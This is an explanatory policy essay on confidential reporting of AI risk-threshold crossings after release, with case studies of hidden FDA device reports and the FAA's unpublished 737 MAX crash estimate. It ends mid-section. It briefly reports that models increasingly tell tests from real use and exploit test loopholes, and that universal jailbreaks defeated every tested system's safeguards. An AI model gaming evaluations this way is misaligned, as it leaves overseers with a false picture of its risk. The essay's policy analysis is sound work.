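# Confidential reporting to regulators when an AI model exceeds its developer's risk thresholds

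## What a regulator-only report is and why a released model's risk can change

A regulator-only report is an account of a failure or risk that an organisation sends to a public authority and that the law shields from general publication. Makers of medical devices, aircraft manufacturers, banks and software vendors all tell government bodies about some problems that their customers learn of much later, or never. Since 2025, governments have begun to ask something similar of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. AI adds a difficulty because a model can become more dangerous after its developer releases it, sometimes without anyone altering it, and most existing reporting duties start either at release or once somebody has been harmed.

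A regulator-only report gives information to a body that can act on it and withholds it from everyone else. Public disclosure, such as a recall notice, informs everyone. Companies can also share information confidentially with one another, for example by warning of an attack through an information-sharing association, and regulators may never learn of it. In practice these arrangements overlap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, suggests that agencies could receive reports in confidence and then pass anonymised findings to other developers.

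### Three questions

The most important differences between confidential reporting regimes are what triggers a report, who may see it, and what the authority does next.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared nine American industries and described how a danger develops. A hazard is a flaw in the system. It becomes a situation when outside conditions could set it off, and may then lead to a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) and then a harm event. A legislature can require reporting at any of these stages, and the wording of the requirement affects what companies report. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this gap, consumer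 complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

A report can be confidential to different degrees. A public-records exemption lets an authority refuse a journalist's request for the report, but it may not stop a court from ordering the company to produce it in a lawsuit or the authority from sharing it with another agency.

Follow-up is whatever happens after the report arrives, which may be questions, inspections, orders, warnings to other companies, penalties, or nothing. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both to learn from reports and to punish people based on them, since the prospect of a fine deters reporting. American aviation addressed this by separating the two roles. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA runs the voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identities from the reports, and the regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with certain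 exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted 23 of about 800 companies, so separating the roles does not guarantee participation.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. In one survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law protected those reports from use in court. The survey asked individuals what they would do about voluntary reports, and a company with a legal duty to report is in a different position. But companies also respond to the fear of litigation, and those that expect a document to turn up in court may write less down, leaving regulators and everyone else less to read.

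Secrecy also protects commercial information and keeps useful detail from attackers, who could follow a precise description of how to make a model help with a weapon until somebody fixes the problem. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies can publish what their competitors already know with little commercial harm, and can give the sensitive remainder to government if government stores it securely. On security, they separate general facts about a model's risks, which can usually be public, from specific vulnerabilities, which should first be disclosed to those able to fix them. Protecting trade secrets therefore justifies redacting some passages, and security mostly justifies delaying publication. Only the argument that secrecy encourages candour supports keeping the whole report confidential permanently.

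A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the company or the regulator. Companies sometimes mislead regulators. Wei and Heim recount that when American rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that defects existed, and one later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems the regulator had identified. Regulators may also avoid collecting reports that would make them look bad, and a close working relationship with an industry can lead to regulatory capture. When reports are secret, the public cannot tell whether a regulator ignored a warning or never received one. Bommasani and colleagues would in many cases put public disclosure ahead of disclosure to government alone, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm from a technology.

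Anonymised summaries and legal protection for whistleblowers weaken this objection but don't remove it. No one has settled the trade-off for AI by measuring it. Wei and Heim say they did not weigh all the benefits and drawbacks of AI incident reporting.

### Internal risk thresholds

An internal risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability or risk, set by the developer, at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. Safeguards are anything that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or restricting access. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025 and that nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. The companies set these thresholds in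 much the same way. Each works out how a model could lead to severe harm, decides what the model would need to be able to do for that to happen, and tests for it.

Take an invented case. A developer worried about hacking assembles 100 expert-level break-in tasks and announces that it will not sell any model that solves more than 20 of them until it has added strong filters and checks on customers. Its new model solves 5, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. Six months later the same model solves 30. The developer is now past its own threshold, nobody has come to harm, and the company may have broken no law. (Real thresholds are usually harder to read than this one, because most companies describe an ability in words and do not name a score.)

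The number of tasks a model solves also measures only part of its risk, which depends on its safeguards too. A developer may accept a very capable model with working safeguards but not a weaker one whose safeguards have just failed.

### How the risk from a released model rises

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early statement of the problem, traced danger after release to risks that testing had missed and to later gains in what the released model can do. It warned that such gains could arrive quickly compared with the months developers spend on a new base model, and might be hard to predict. It proposed that companies prepare a range of responses in advance, from blocking particular users to withdrawing the model. Evidence since then has mostly supported these claims and shows more specifically how a released model can become more dangerous.

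Further training is the only route that necessarily alters the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers do it when they ship small updates, which O'Brien and colleagues considered dangerous if nobody reassesses the risk each time. Outsiders can also do it if the developer has published the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). It typically costs under 1% of the original training bill, according to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Fine-tuning can also wear away safety behaviour. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing that damage, examined modified versions of small open-weight models and warned that organisations may reuse such versions without repeating the original safety training. Its sample favours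 well-documented variants and includes some whose makers removed refusals on purpose, so it is weak evidence of how often the loss happens by accident.

Every other route can leave the weights unchanged. The first is new tools and agent software. The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, consists of the instructions, tools, memory and checking rules that let it work through a long task. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of three models fixed and had each model improve its own harness. A model attempted a set of tasks, the system grouped its failures by cause, and the model proposed small edits. The system kept an edit only if it raised the pass rate on at least one of two task sets and lowered it on neither. On a benchmark of command-line work, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on tasks whose records it had never seen,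 and scores improved for all nine pairings of model and benchmark. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because the starting harness was deliberately minimal and the scores on the unseen tasks helped decide which edits were kept.

Stronger models seem to gain less ability from added agent software, also called a scaffold or harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), such software raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750 but Gemini-3.5-flash's only from 0.761 to 0.871, and it could make a strong model worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the advantage from outside scaffolds on a software-engineering benchmark peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then shrank. The harness can also affect safety: *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that with stronger models the same task might end in harm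 under one harness and not under another. A developer that has tested a model only inside its own agent software therefore knows rather little about how safely it behaves inside a customer's.

A released model can also become more capable when it is given more computing power per answer. Testers cap the number of tokens (short chunks of text) that a model may use on each attempt. When AISI and the security firm Irregular raised that cap to 50 million for a set of hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*,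 estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the leading models could finish four times out of five from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. As prices fall, more people can afford the larger budget. More tokens do not always help, though. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Better testing sometimes reveals a danger that was already present when a model was released. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and concluded that tests with a fixed budget can understate ability by more as models advance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous abilities could also escape notice before release because models now more often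 distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In such cases the estimated risk has risen but the actual risk has not, a distinction that hardly matters to a regulator because the developer chose its safeguards based on the old estimate.

A released model's risk can also rise when somebody finds a way past its safeguards, even if the estimate of its abilities hasn't changed. AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, so a law that made every jailbreak reportable would probably cover every model on the market. But AISI also measured a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to break two models released six months apart. A workable trigger would have to depend on how much work a bypass takes and what it lets people do.

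A released model's risk can change simply because different people use it or because people use it more heavily. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company with a long record of safe operation raises its hourly limit on prompts because customers ask for it. Home-made agent tools that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now work, and start-ups package them for the mass market. A political group then uses them to destabilise a small country, which the company learns from journalists. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that connecting a model to new systems may introduce risks that the assessment before release did not cover.

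Leaked weights are the hardest case to undo because the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. It can do everything the original could, and its holder can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring and train it further. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies work only while the developer controls access. In another of their scenarios, Company B's model leaks, users exploit it to devise attacks on the filters around Company C's more capable model, and Company C has to withdraw its product even though its own model has not changed.

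### Why duties tied to release or to harm miss these changes

Under a duty tied to release, a developer tests its model and files a report of the result. In the hacking example, the report would record 5 tasks out of 100. That result would still be accurate for the day of the test, but the developer would not have to update the report when the figure reached 30.

Under a duty tied to harm, the company would file only after somebody had used the extra ability. Current AI law leans this way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the incident rules in California and the European Union apply mostly to death, injury or other damage, with exceptions such as the theft of weights under the EU's code. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from a small set of tightly defined harms, because broad criteria elsewhere have buried the important reports among trivial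 ones, and a death is much easier to recognise than a crossed threshold. But the regulator then learns of very few incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Waiting for the first injury may be tolerable with a faulty infusion pump, but it is much harder to justify with a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

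An earlier trigger works only if somebody notices that it has been met, and nobody tells the developer when a customer builds better agent software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three sources for monitoring after release, which are data about how others integrate and use the model, data from the applications themselves, and records of incidents and their effects. A developer may hold much of the first but little of the second, and for a leaked copy it may have neither. A duty to report a crossed threshold would also need a duty to retest, because a developer that never repeats its tests will never have a crossing to report. The retests would need a generous computing budget and the best agent software that outsiders have produced. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's survey set out when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

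## Medical device failures reported only to the FDA

American law requires medical device manufacturers to report some failures even if no one has been hurt. For about twenty years, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, let certain manufacturers meet that duty by submitting spreadsheets that doctors and patients had no practical way to consult. The data eventually became public, so we can compare what the FDA knew with what everyone else could see.

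### The ordinary duty to report

Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. For example, it must report a pump that stops in the middle of an infusion, even if a nurse is standing beside it and the patient is unharmed.

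The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report an event to the FDA after becoming aware of it. The deadline is 5 working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has designated that kind of event for faster reporting.

Hospitals and nursing homes have a narrower duty. Within 10 working days, they must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report malfunctions, so the FDA usually learns of a harmless one only if someone complains to the manufacturer and the manufacturer decides that the complaint is reportable. Manufacturers must keep files of complaints and evaluate whether each one is reportable.

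Most reports arrive on time, but some are very late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) describes a study in *The BMJ* of manufacturers' first reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers took more than 180 days to file 9.1% of them, and a small number of companies accounted for most of the late reports.

Reports of medical device failures are normally public. The FDA receives more than two million a year and has published them since 1999 in a searchable database called MAUDE. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that the agency must first delete trade secrets, confidential commercial information, private medical details and the identities of the reporter and the hospital. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single database that publishes reports in real time for all the products it regulates, and it scheduled device reports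 to move there by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note on the change, points out that the reporting duties stay the same.

### Alternative summary reporting

In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, since renamed KFF Health News, published an investigation of a parallel channel. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* includes an account of its origins from Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped to set it up. After scandals over under-reporting, Congress and the agency had made changes that exposed device companies to criminal penalties. Thousands of reports then arrived each month, and about 15 staff had to review them. Many were so alike that Kessler called reading them one by one "mind-numbing". (Fear of penalties is supposed to deter reporting, but these were penalties for staying silent, and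 they seem to have had the opposite effect.)

Kessler's solution, known as alternative summary reporting, used a provision that lets manufacturers ask for exemptions from the normal rules. A company applied for an exemption covering specific, well-understood problems with a specific device, then sent the FDA a spreadsheet of those problems every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing individual reports. Each row gave such things as the date, the model and a code for what had gone wrong. Reviewers could scan the rows for new problems or a sudden increase in old ones.

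Companies had to report deaths through the ordinary channel, except for sudden cardiac deaths in patients who had had certain heart valves for at least five years. When a company put an ineligible event in a spreadsheet, the FDA's standard practice was to require an individual report, and it sometimes revoked the exemptions of companies that kept doing this.

According to the FDA, the public could not see the spreadsheets because companies did not submit them in a format that worked with MAUDE. Kessler recalled that the list of exempted devices was public at the start, when there were only a few, and he did not know why that had changed. By 2019 the FDA was declining to provide a complete list. A member of the public who found out about an exemption could file a freedom of information request, which could take up to two years. In practice, the reports were available only to the regulator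 because the procedure was obscure and records requests were slow, not because a law made them confidential.

### What the investigation found

Companies had sent at least 1.1 million reports of injuries and malfunctions through this channel since 2016. The annual total rose from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017. The FDA said about 100 devices had received exemptions over the years, including mechanical ventilators and the balloon pumps used to support circulation.

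The largest gap the reporters documented was for surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during an operation. For 2016, MAUDE held 84 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA's internal database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. If a stapler fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death within minutes.

This mostly misled people who had checked the public reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a stapler lock up during an appendix operation, searched the FDA's public database for similar cases and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. An engineer who helps hospitals decide what equipment to buy regularly scanned the public reports but had never heard of the summary programme. Nor had any of the device specialists at the ECRI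 Institute, a non-profit that advises hospitals on hazards, or Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017.

None of them had any reason to suspect a gap, because MAUDE contained some stapler reports, including reports of deaths, and so looked like a complete record of a device that seldom failed. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said a sales representative could print out only the public reports and not mention the rest. The exemptions probably distorted comparisons between manufacturers too. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, told the reporters that it had used the exemptions for staplers until July 2017, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. A surgeon comparing the two in MAUDE would have seen all of Ethicon's reports but only some of Covidien's.

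When exemptions ended, public reports rose sharply. Medtronic reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving its surgical staples (a separate product from the staplers) in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Someone relying only on MAUDE could have concluded that the staples had become much worse.

Other exemptions let manufacturers combine many events in one report. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits, in one case 1,175 of them. Heart valve makers could summarise deaths recorded in medical registries, up to 297 in a single filing by one company. The manufacturers argued that this prevented duplicates, which is a reasonable concern when the registry has removed patients' identities. But anyone counting filings could have underestimated the number of injuries or deaths by a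 factor of hundreds. In a follow-up, KFF Health News found that soon after a recall the FDA had agreed with Medtronic to keep malfunction reports on the recalled device out of public view, and that these reports had reached 50,000.

The number of injuries that earlier publication would have prevented is harder to estimate. One patient who later sued Covidien told KFF Health News that the company might have made its staplers safer if the information had been available. Her claim is plausible, but she was a party to a lawsuit, and the claim cannot be tested. Surgeons also cannot tell from the raw count how often staplers fail, because it leaves out the operations that went well. But Kwazneski could have learned from it that the problem he saw was a recurring one.

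### The FDA's defence and the end of the programme

The FDA ended the programme in June 2019. Jeff Shuren, the head of its device centre, explained the decision in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* and also defended the agency's past conduct. He said it had granted 108 exemptions since 1997, all for well-known risks that often already appeared in the product's labelling. He argued that summaries let staff deal efficiently with familiar problems and look for unfamiliar ones. He added that device reports were only one of the agency's sources and were prone to errors and duplication.

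This is a good argument for letting a short-staffed agency receive bulk data. It does not explain why outsiders could not have the same data, and the FDA gave no reason beyond the file format. The argument also depends on who knows about a "well-known" risk. The FDA and the manufacturer knew that staplers misfired, but Kwazneski, who used them, could not find out how often they did.

From 2017 the FDA required companies that kept an exemption to file a public "companion" report giving the number of events in each spreadsheet. The agency could therefore say that the data since then were in MAUDE, except for breast implant reports. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs professionals, contrasted that statement with FDA figures showing that the agency had accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the alternative programme in the first nine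 months of 2018. The statement and the figures can both be true if the public could see only the totals while the FDA held the details of each event.

In June 2019 the FDA revoked the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers that had them and posted the files from 1999 onwards. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents. The FDA's page gives over six million records, some of which update earlier ones. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* says that breast implant makers had used summary reporting for more than 350,000 apparent injuries.

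The FDA began a review of stapler safety soon after the Kaiser investigation appeared. In October 2021 it issued updated guidance, wrote to healthcare providers about safe use and reclassified the staplers so that it could oversee them more closely. It had been receiving stapler spreadsheets since the programme's early years. An FDA official, S. Lori Brown, noted more than 5,100 stapler reports from the first 28 months in a 2004 paper, and had called the deaths in the public data a reason for concern. The agency may have had unannounced work under way, but the sequence suggests that publicity did more than the reports to prompt follow-up.

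Summary reporting continues under a successor programme, which lets makers of about 5,600 types of device report malfunctions in quarterly batches. These batches are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the FDA has also continued to allow summaries through exemptions that it never made public. The evidence comes from a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues in *The BMJ*, which HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes in more detail. The researchers examined all 6,308 summary reports in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025, which covered 159,503 events. Devices in the highest risk class accounted for 91% of the events. Annual use of summaries more than doubled between 2020 and 2024. In 57% of the reports the manufacturer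 identified no problem with the device or its use, and 55% missed the 30-day deadline. For 423 reports the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events, which left 11,902 events out of the count, so a published total is useful only if someone checks it.

### Trend reporting in the European Union

European law treats frequent minor problems differently. Under Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer does not have to report each one. It must state in advance how often it expects them, what period it will observe, and how it will decide whether a rise in their frequency or severity is statistically significant. It must tell the authorities about any such rise that could upset the balance between the device's risks and benefits. The authorities may make their own assessment and require the manufacturer to act.

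Suppose that hospitals are using 10,000 of a company's infusion pumps. The pumps occasionally sound a false alarm, which a nurse clears in seconds. The company's documents give an expected rate of 2 false alarms per 1,000 pumps each quarter, or 20 in all. Real counts will scatter around 20. The company has said that it will model the scatter with a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events occur in a fixed period at a constant average rate. It will treat a count as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that high less than 1% of the time:

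$$P(X \geq k \mid \lambda = 20) < 0.01$$

Here $X$ is the number of alarms in a quarter, $\lambda$ is the expected number, and the smallest $k$ that meets the condition is 32. In the first quarter the hospitals log 24 alarms. Chance would produce 24 or more in about one quarter out of five, so the company does nothing. In the second quarter they log 33. The probability of 33 or more is about 0.5%, so the company has to consider what the rise means. Nurses who hear too many false alarms start to ignore real ones, so the company files a trend report even though no patient has been harmed.

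The result depends heavily on how many pumps are in use. With 20,000 pumps, the company would expect 40 alarms a quarter, so 33 would be fewer than expected. With 1,000, it would expect only 2, and even three times that number would not reach the 1% limit, because chance produces 6 or more alarms about 1.7% of the time. A large rise in alarms from a rarely used device can therefore go unreported for a while. The result also depends on the limit and the expected rate that the company chooses. In the original example, 29 alarms would have reached a 5% limit, and if the company had declared an expected rate of 4 per 1,000, it would not have had to explain 33. An authority has to scrutinise the baseline when the company sets it, as bank supervisors must with the statistical limits that banks place on their trading losses.

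The FDA's "well-known" category had no such baseline, so a stapler malfunction could become twice as common and still count as well known. Reviewers were supposed to notice spikes in the spreadsheets, but the company had not committed to any figure that would count as a spike. The FDA also warns that its reports cannot be used to calculate rates, because events are under-reported and the agency does not know how often people use the devices.

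### Applying this to a developer's own threshold

The most useful idea to borrow from Article 88 is that the law can attach a duty to a number the company sets itself. The regulator then need not work out what level of hacking ability is dangerous. In the earlier invented example, the model completed 30 out of 100 break-in tasks, against a declared limit of 20. A rule modelled on Article 88 would make that score reportable on the day the developer obtained it.

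The American malfunction trigger also transfers fairly directly to AI safeguards. If a tester finds a way to make a model give real help with a weapon, nobody has been hurt, but the same failure would be likely to contribute to serious harm if someone else exploited it. Without a reporting threshold based on how much effort a bypass takes, though, an AI regulator would receive the same flood of similar reports that led the FDA to introduce summary reports.

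Article 88's statistical approach would work less well for AI models. It was designed for events that are minor, numerous and roughly independent. Bypasses of a model's filters are less independent, because people who find one often share it, so a quarter with few bypasses is weak evidence that the next will have few. A developer could still declare how many successful bypasses it expects per million conversations and report a significant rise. But for the gravest risks, a single success might be catastrophic, and there would be no trend to detect.

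A capability threshold is a score on a test, and scores can vary from run to run. A model that solves 21 of the 100 tasks today, just over a threshold of 20, might solve 19 tomorrow. If the law required the developer to show a statistically significant excess over 20, a model that solved 25 might go unreported. Without that requirement, some reports would be false alarms. When reports are confidential, false alarms seem less harmful than missed reports.

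Device makers also learn of failures through user complaints, a source that AI developers mostly lack. Surgeons complain when a stapler jams because they want it fixed, but someone who has used a model to plan an attack will not report that it helped. A developer would have to find most of these failures through its own monitoring and testing, so a duty to evaluate complaints, the foundation of the American device system, would miss the most important cases.

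In the stapler case, the companion report of 2017 made the count public and kept the details private. A similar rule for AI would at least let outsiders know that confidential reports had been filed. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, though, because so few companies have models near the dangerous levels. If a regulator announced that one developer had reported crossing a biological weapons threshold, outsiders might identify the company within a day. The regulator could delay the count or combine several kinds of report, but customers would then be uninformed for longer.

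## The Boeing 737 MAX risk estimate between two crashes

In December 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime unless Boeing changed the flight-control software. The FAA did not publish the estimate. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing rewrote the software, and three months later a second one crashed. The FAA had approved the same aircraft in March 2017, and its estimate of the risk rose because it learned from the first crash how one of the aircraft's systems could fail.

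### What an aircraft maker must report

Under the federal regulation 14 CFR 21.3, a company that holds the FAA's approval for an aircraft design must report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has led to one of a list of occurrences. These include engine failures, some fires, and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The company must also report a defect in a product it has already shipped if it determines that the defect could lead to one of these occurrences. It generally has 24 hours from either determination to report.

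Like the FDA's malfunction rule, this covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. But the duty begins only when the company concludes that its own product is dangerous, so a company that judges a defect harmless does not have to report it.

Airlines also voluntarily give the FAA a great deal of safety data. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, bars the FAA from disclosing such data if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing the data, that the data helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety responsibilities. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme uses shared data to look for hazards across the industry before they cause accidents. In testimony published by the House Transportation Committee (2020), FAA administrator Stephen Dickson said that the programme removes the identities of airlines and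 crews and that participants have shared more data as their trust in it has grown.

The 737 MAX estimate did not fall into this category, since FAA engineers produced it themselves.

### The Lion Air crash and the emergency directive

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. When that sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. On flight 610 the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it.

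Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the FAA agreed. The FAA's own engineers did not know the system well either, and reviewed it in detail only after the crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

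On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a public order that operators must follow. It warned that a false reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, and told crews to respond with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser (uncommanded movement of that tail surface). FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the name before issuing the directive. Dickson later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused crews in an emergency, when they needed to recognise the runaway stabiliser, not diagnose its cause.

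Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not clearly indicate an MCAS failure and differed from those they associate with a runaway stabiliser. Boeing described MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after many of them asked for more information.

### How the FAA built its estimate

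FAA engineers completed the risk assessment on 3 December and presented it to an internal review board on 11 December. They used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates how many accidents and deaths a known fault will cause if nobody corrects it. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, that airlines would follow the November directive, and that 99 out of 100 crews would then respond correctly when MCAS misfired. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 on board. With these assumptions, they estimated 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths.

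In simplified form, the calculation multiplies three quantities:

$$N = E \times r \times p$$

Here $N$ is the expected number of fatal accidents, $E$ is the total amount of flying the fleet will do, $r$ is how often a false reading sets off MCAS per unit of flying, and $p$ is the probability that the crew fails to recover. If $N$ is 15.4 and $p$ is 0.01, then $E \times r$ is 1,540, so the FAA's figures imply that about 1,540 crews would face a false activation and about 15 of them would crash. $N$ is proportional to $p$, so if one crew in ten failed to recover, the same fault would cause 154 fatal accidents.

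AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99% of crews to react successfully to an unwanted MCAS activation within 10 seconds. The evidence for this was poor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to one in a simulator, and had called the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

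Real pilots also had more to deal with than one moving control surface. John Cox, an airline captain who testified to the committee, described about seven simultaneous failures as the aircraft left the ground, with the control column shaking loudly in the pilot's hands. He also knew of informal tests, which he called anecdotal, in which North American and European pilots had let the aircraft reach a dangerously high speed. By December 2018 two crews had met the fault in service, on consecutive flights of the same aircraft. The first crew landed safely, and the second crashed on flight 610. Two cases can't establish a rate, and neither crew had seen the directive, but they give little reason to think that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

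### Why the 737 MAX kept flying

The FAA decided that the directive would be enough until Boeing delivered new software, which it expected by July 2019. The estimate of 15 more crashes, which with hindsight looks like a conclusive reason to ground the aircraft, covered several decades and a fleet more than ten times larger than the one then in service. According to FlightGlobal (2019), Dickson said the FAA had made the assessment to help it determine how quickly to require a fix. That decision depends on the risk of a crash before the fix arrives.

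The published inputs allow a rough calculation of that risk. The committee gives the life of the fleet as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45. Suppose the 15.4 accidents are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for either period, and that about 400 aircraft fly during an eight-month wait.

| Share of crews that fail to recover | Fatal accidents over the life of the fleet | Expected fatal accidents during the wait |
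|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| 10% | 154 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 50% | 770 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore 2% or 3%. An official could have thought this tolerable, although it is a high risk to accept to keep one model of airliner flying for eight months. If half of all crews failed to recover, the FAA should have expected about one crash. The decision whether to ground the plane depended almost entirely on the share of crews that would fail to recover, which the FAA had not measured.

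Boeing told FlightGlobal that its TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both organisations had followed the established process. Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the FAA had not really known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the assessment. He later acknowledged in written answers that the agency had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had already decided to require a design change by the time of the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to wait by saying that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things.

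It is unclear how many senior people knew about the estimate. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA declined to tell the committee which of its leaders had known. In February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues briefed the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, and the head of its aviation subcommittee, Rick Larsen, and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387.

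Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 people on board. A sensor had again supplied false data. By 12 March China, Britain, Australia, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX, while the FAA said it had no data to justify doing so. On 13 March Boeing showed FAA officials that the flight paths of the two aircraft were similar and told them about physical evidence from the crash site. The FAA grounded the fleet that day. It later told FlightGlobal that a new TARAM, completed on 12 March, had supported the decision.

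The committee published the December 2018 assessment on 11 December 2019, a year after the review board had seen it. Earlier publication might not have prevented the second crash, because foreign regulators already knew about MCAS and the Lion Air crash and had let the aircraft fly. But the assessment's weakest input was a claim about how airline pilots behave, and airline pilots were well placed to challenge it. The usual arguments for secrecy were also weak, since the estimate would not have helped an attacker and no company had supplied it in confidence. A better argument for secrecy is that FAA engineers might write less frankly if they expected every calculation to be reported in the news.

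### The alert that did not work

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wings meet the air. A cockpit alert was supposed to light up when they disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the aircraft, Boeing discovered that the alert worked only if the customer had bought an optional display, which fewer than 20% of the aircraft had. A software correction in 2015 had tied the alert to the display by mistake, and Boeing had tested and accepted the software without noticing.

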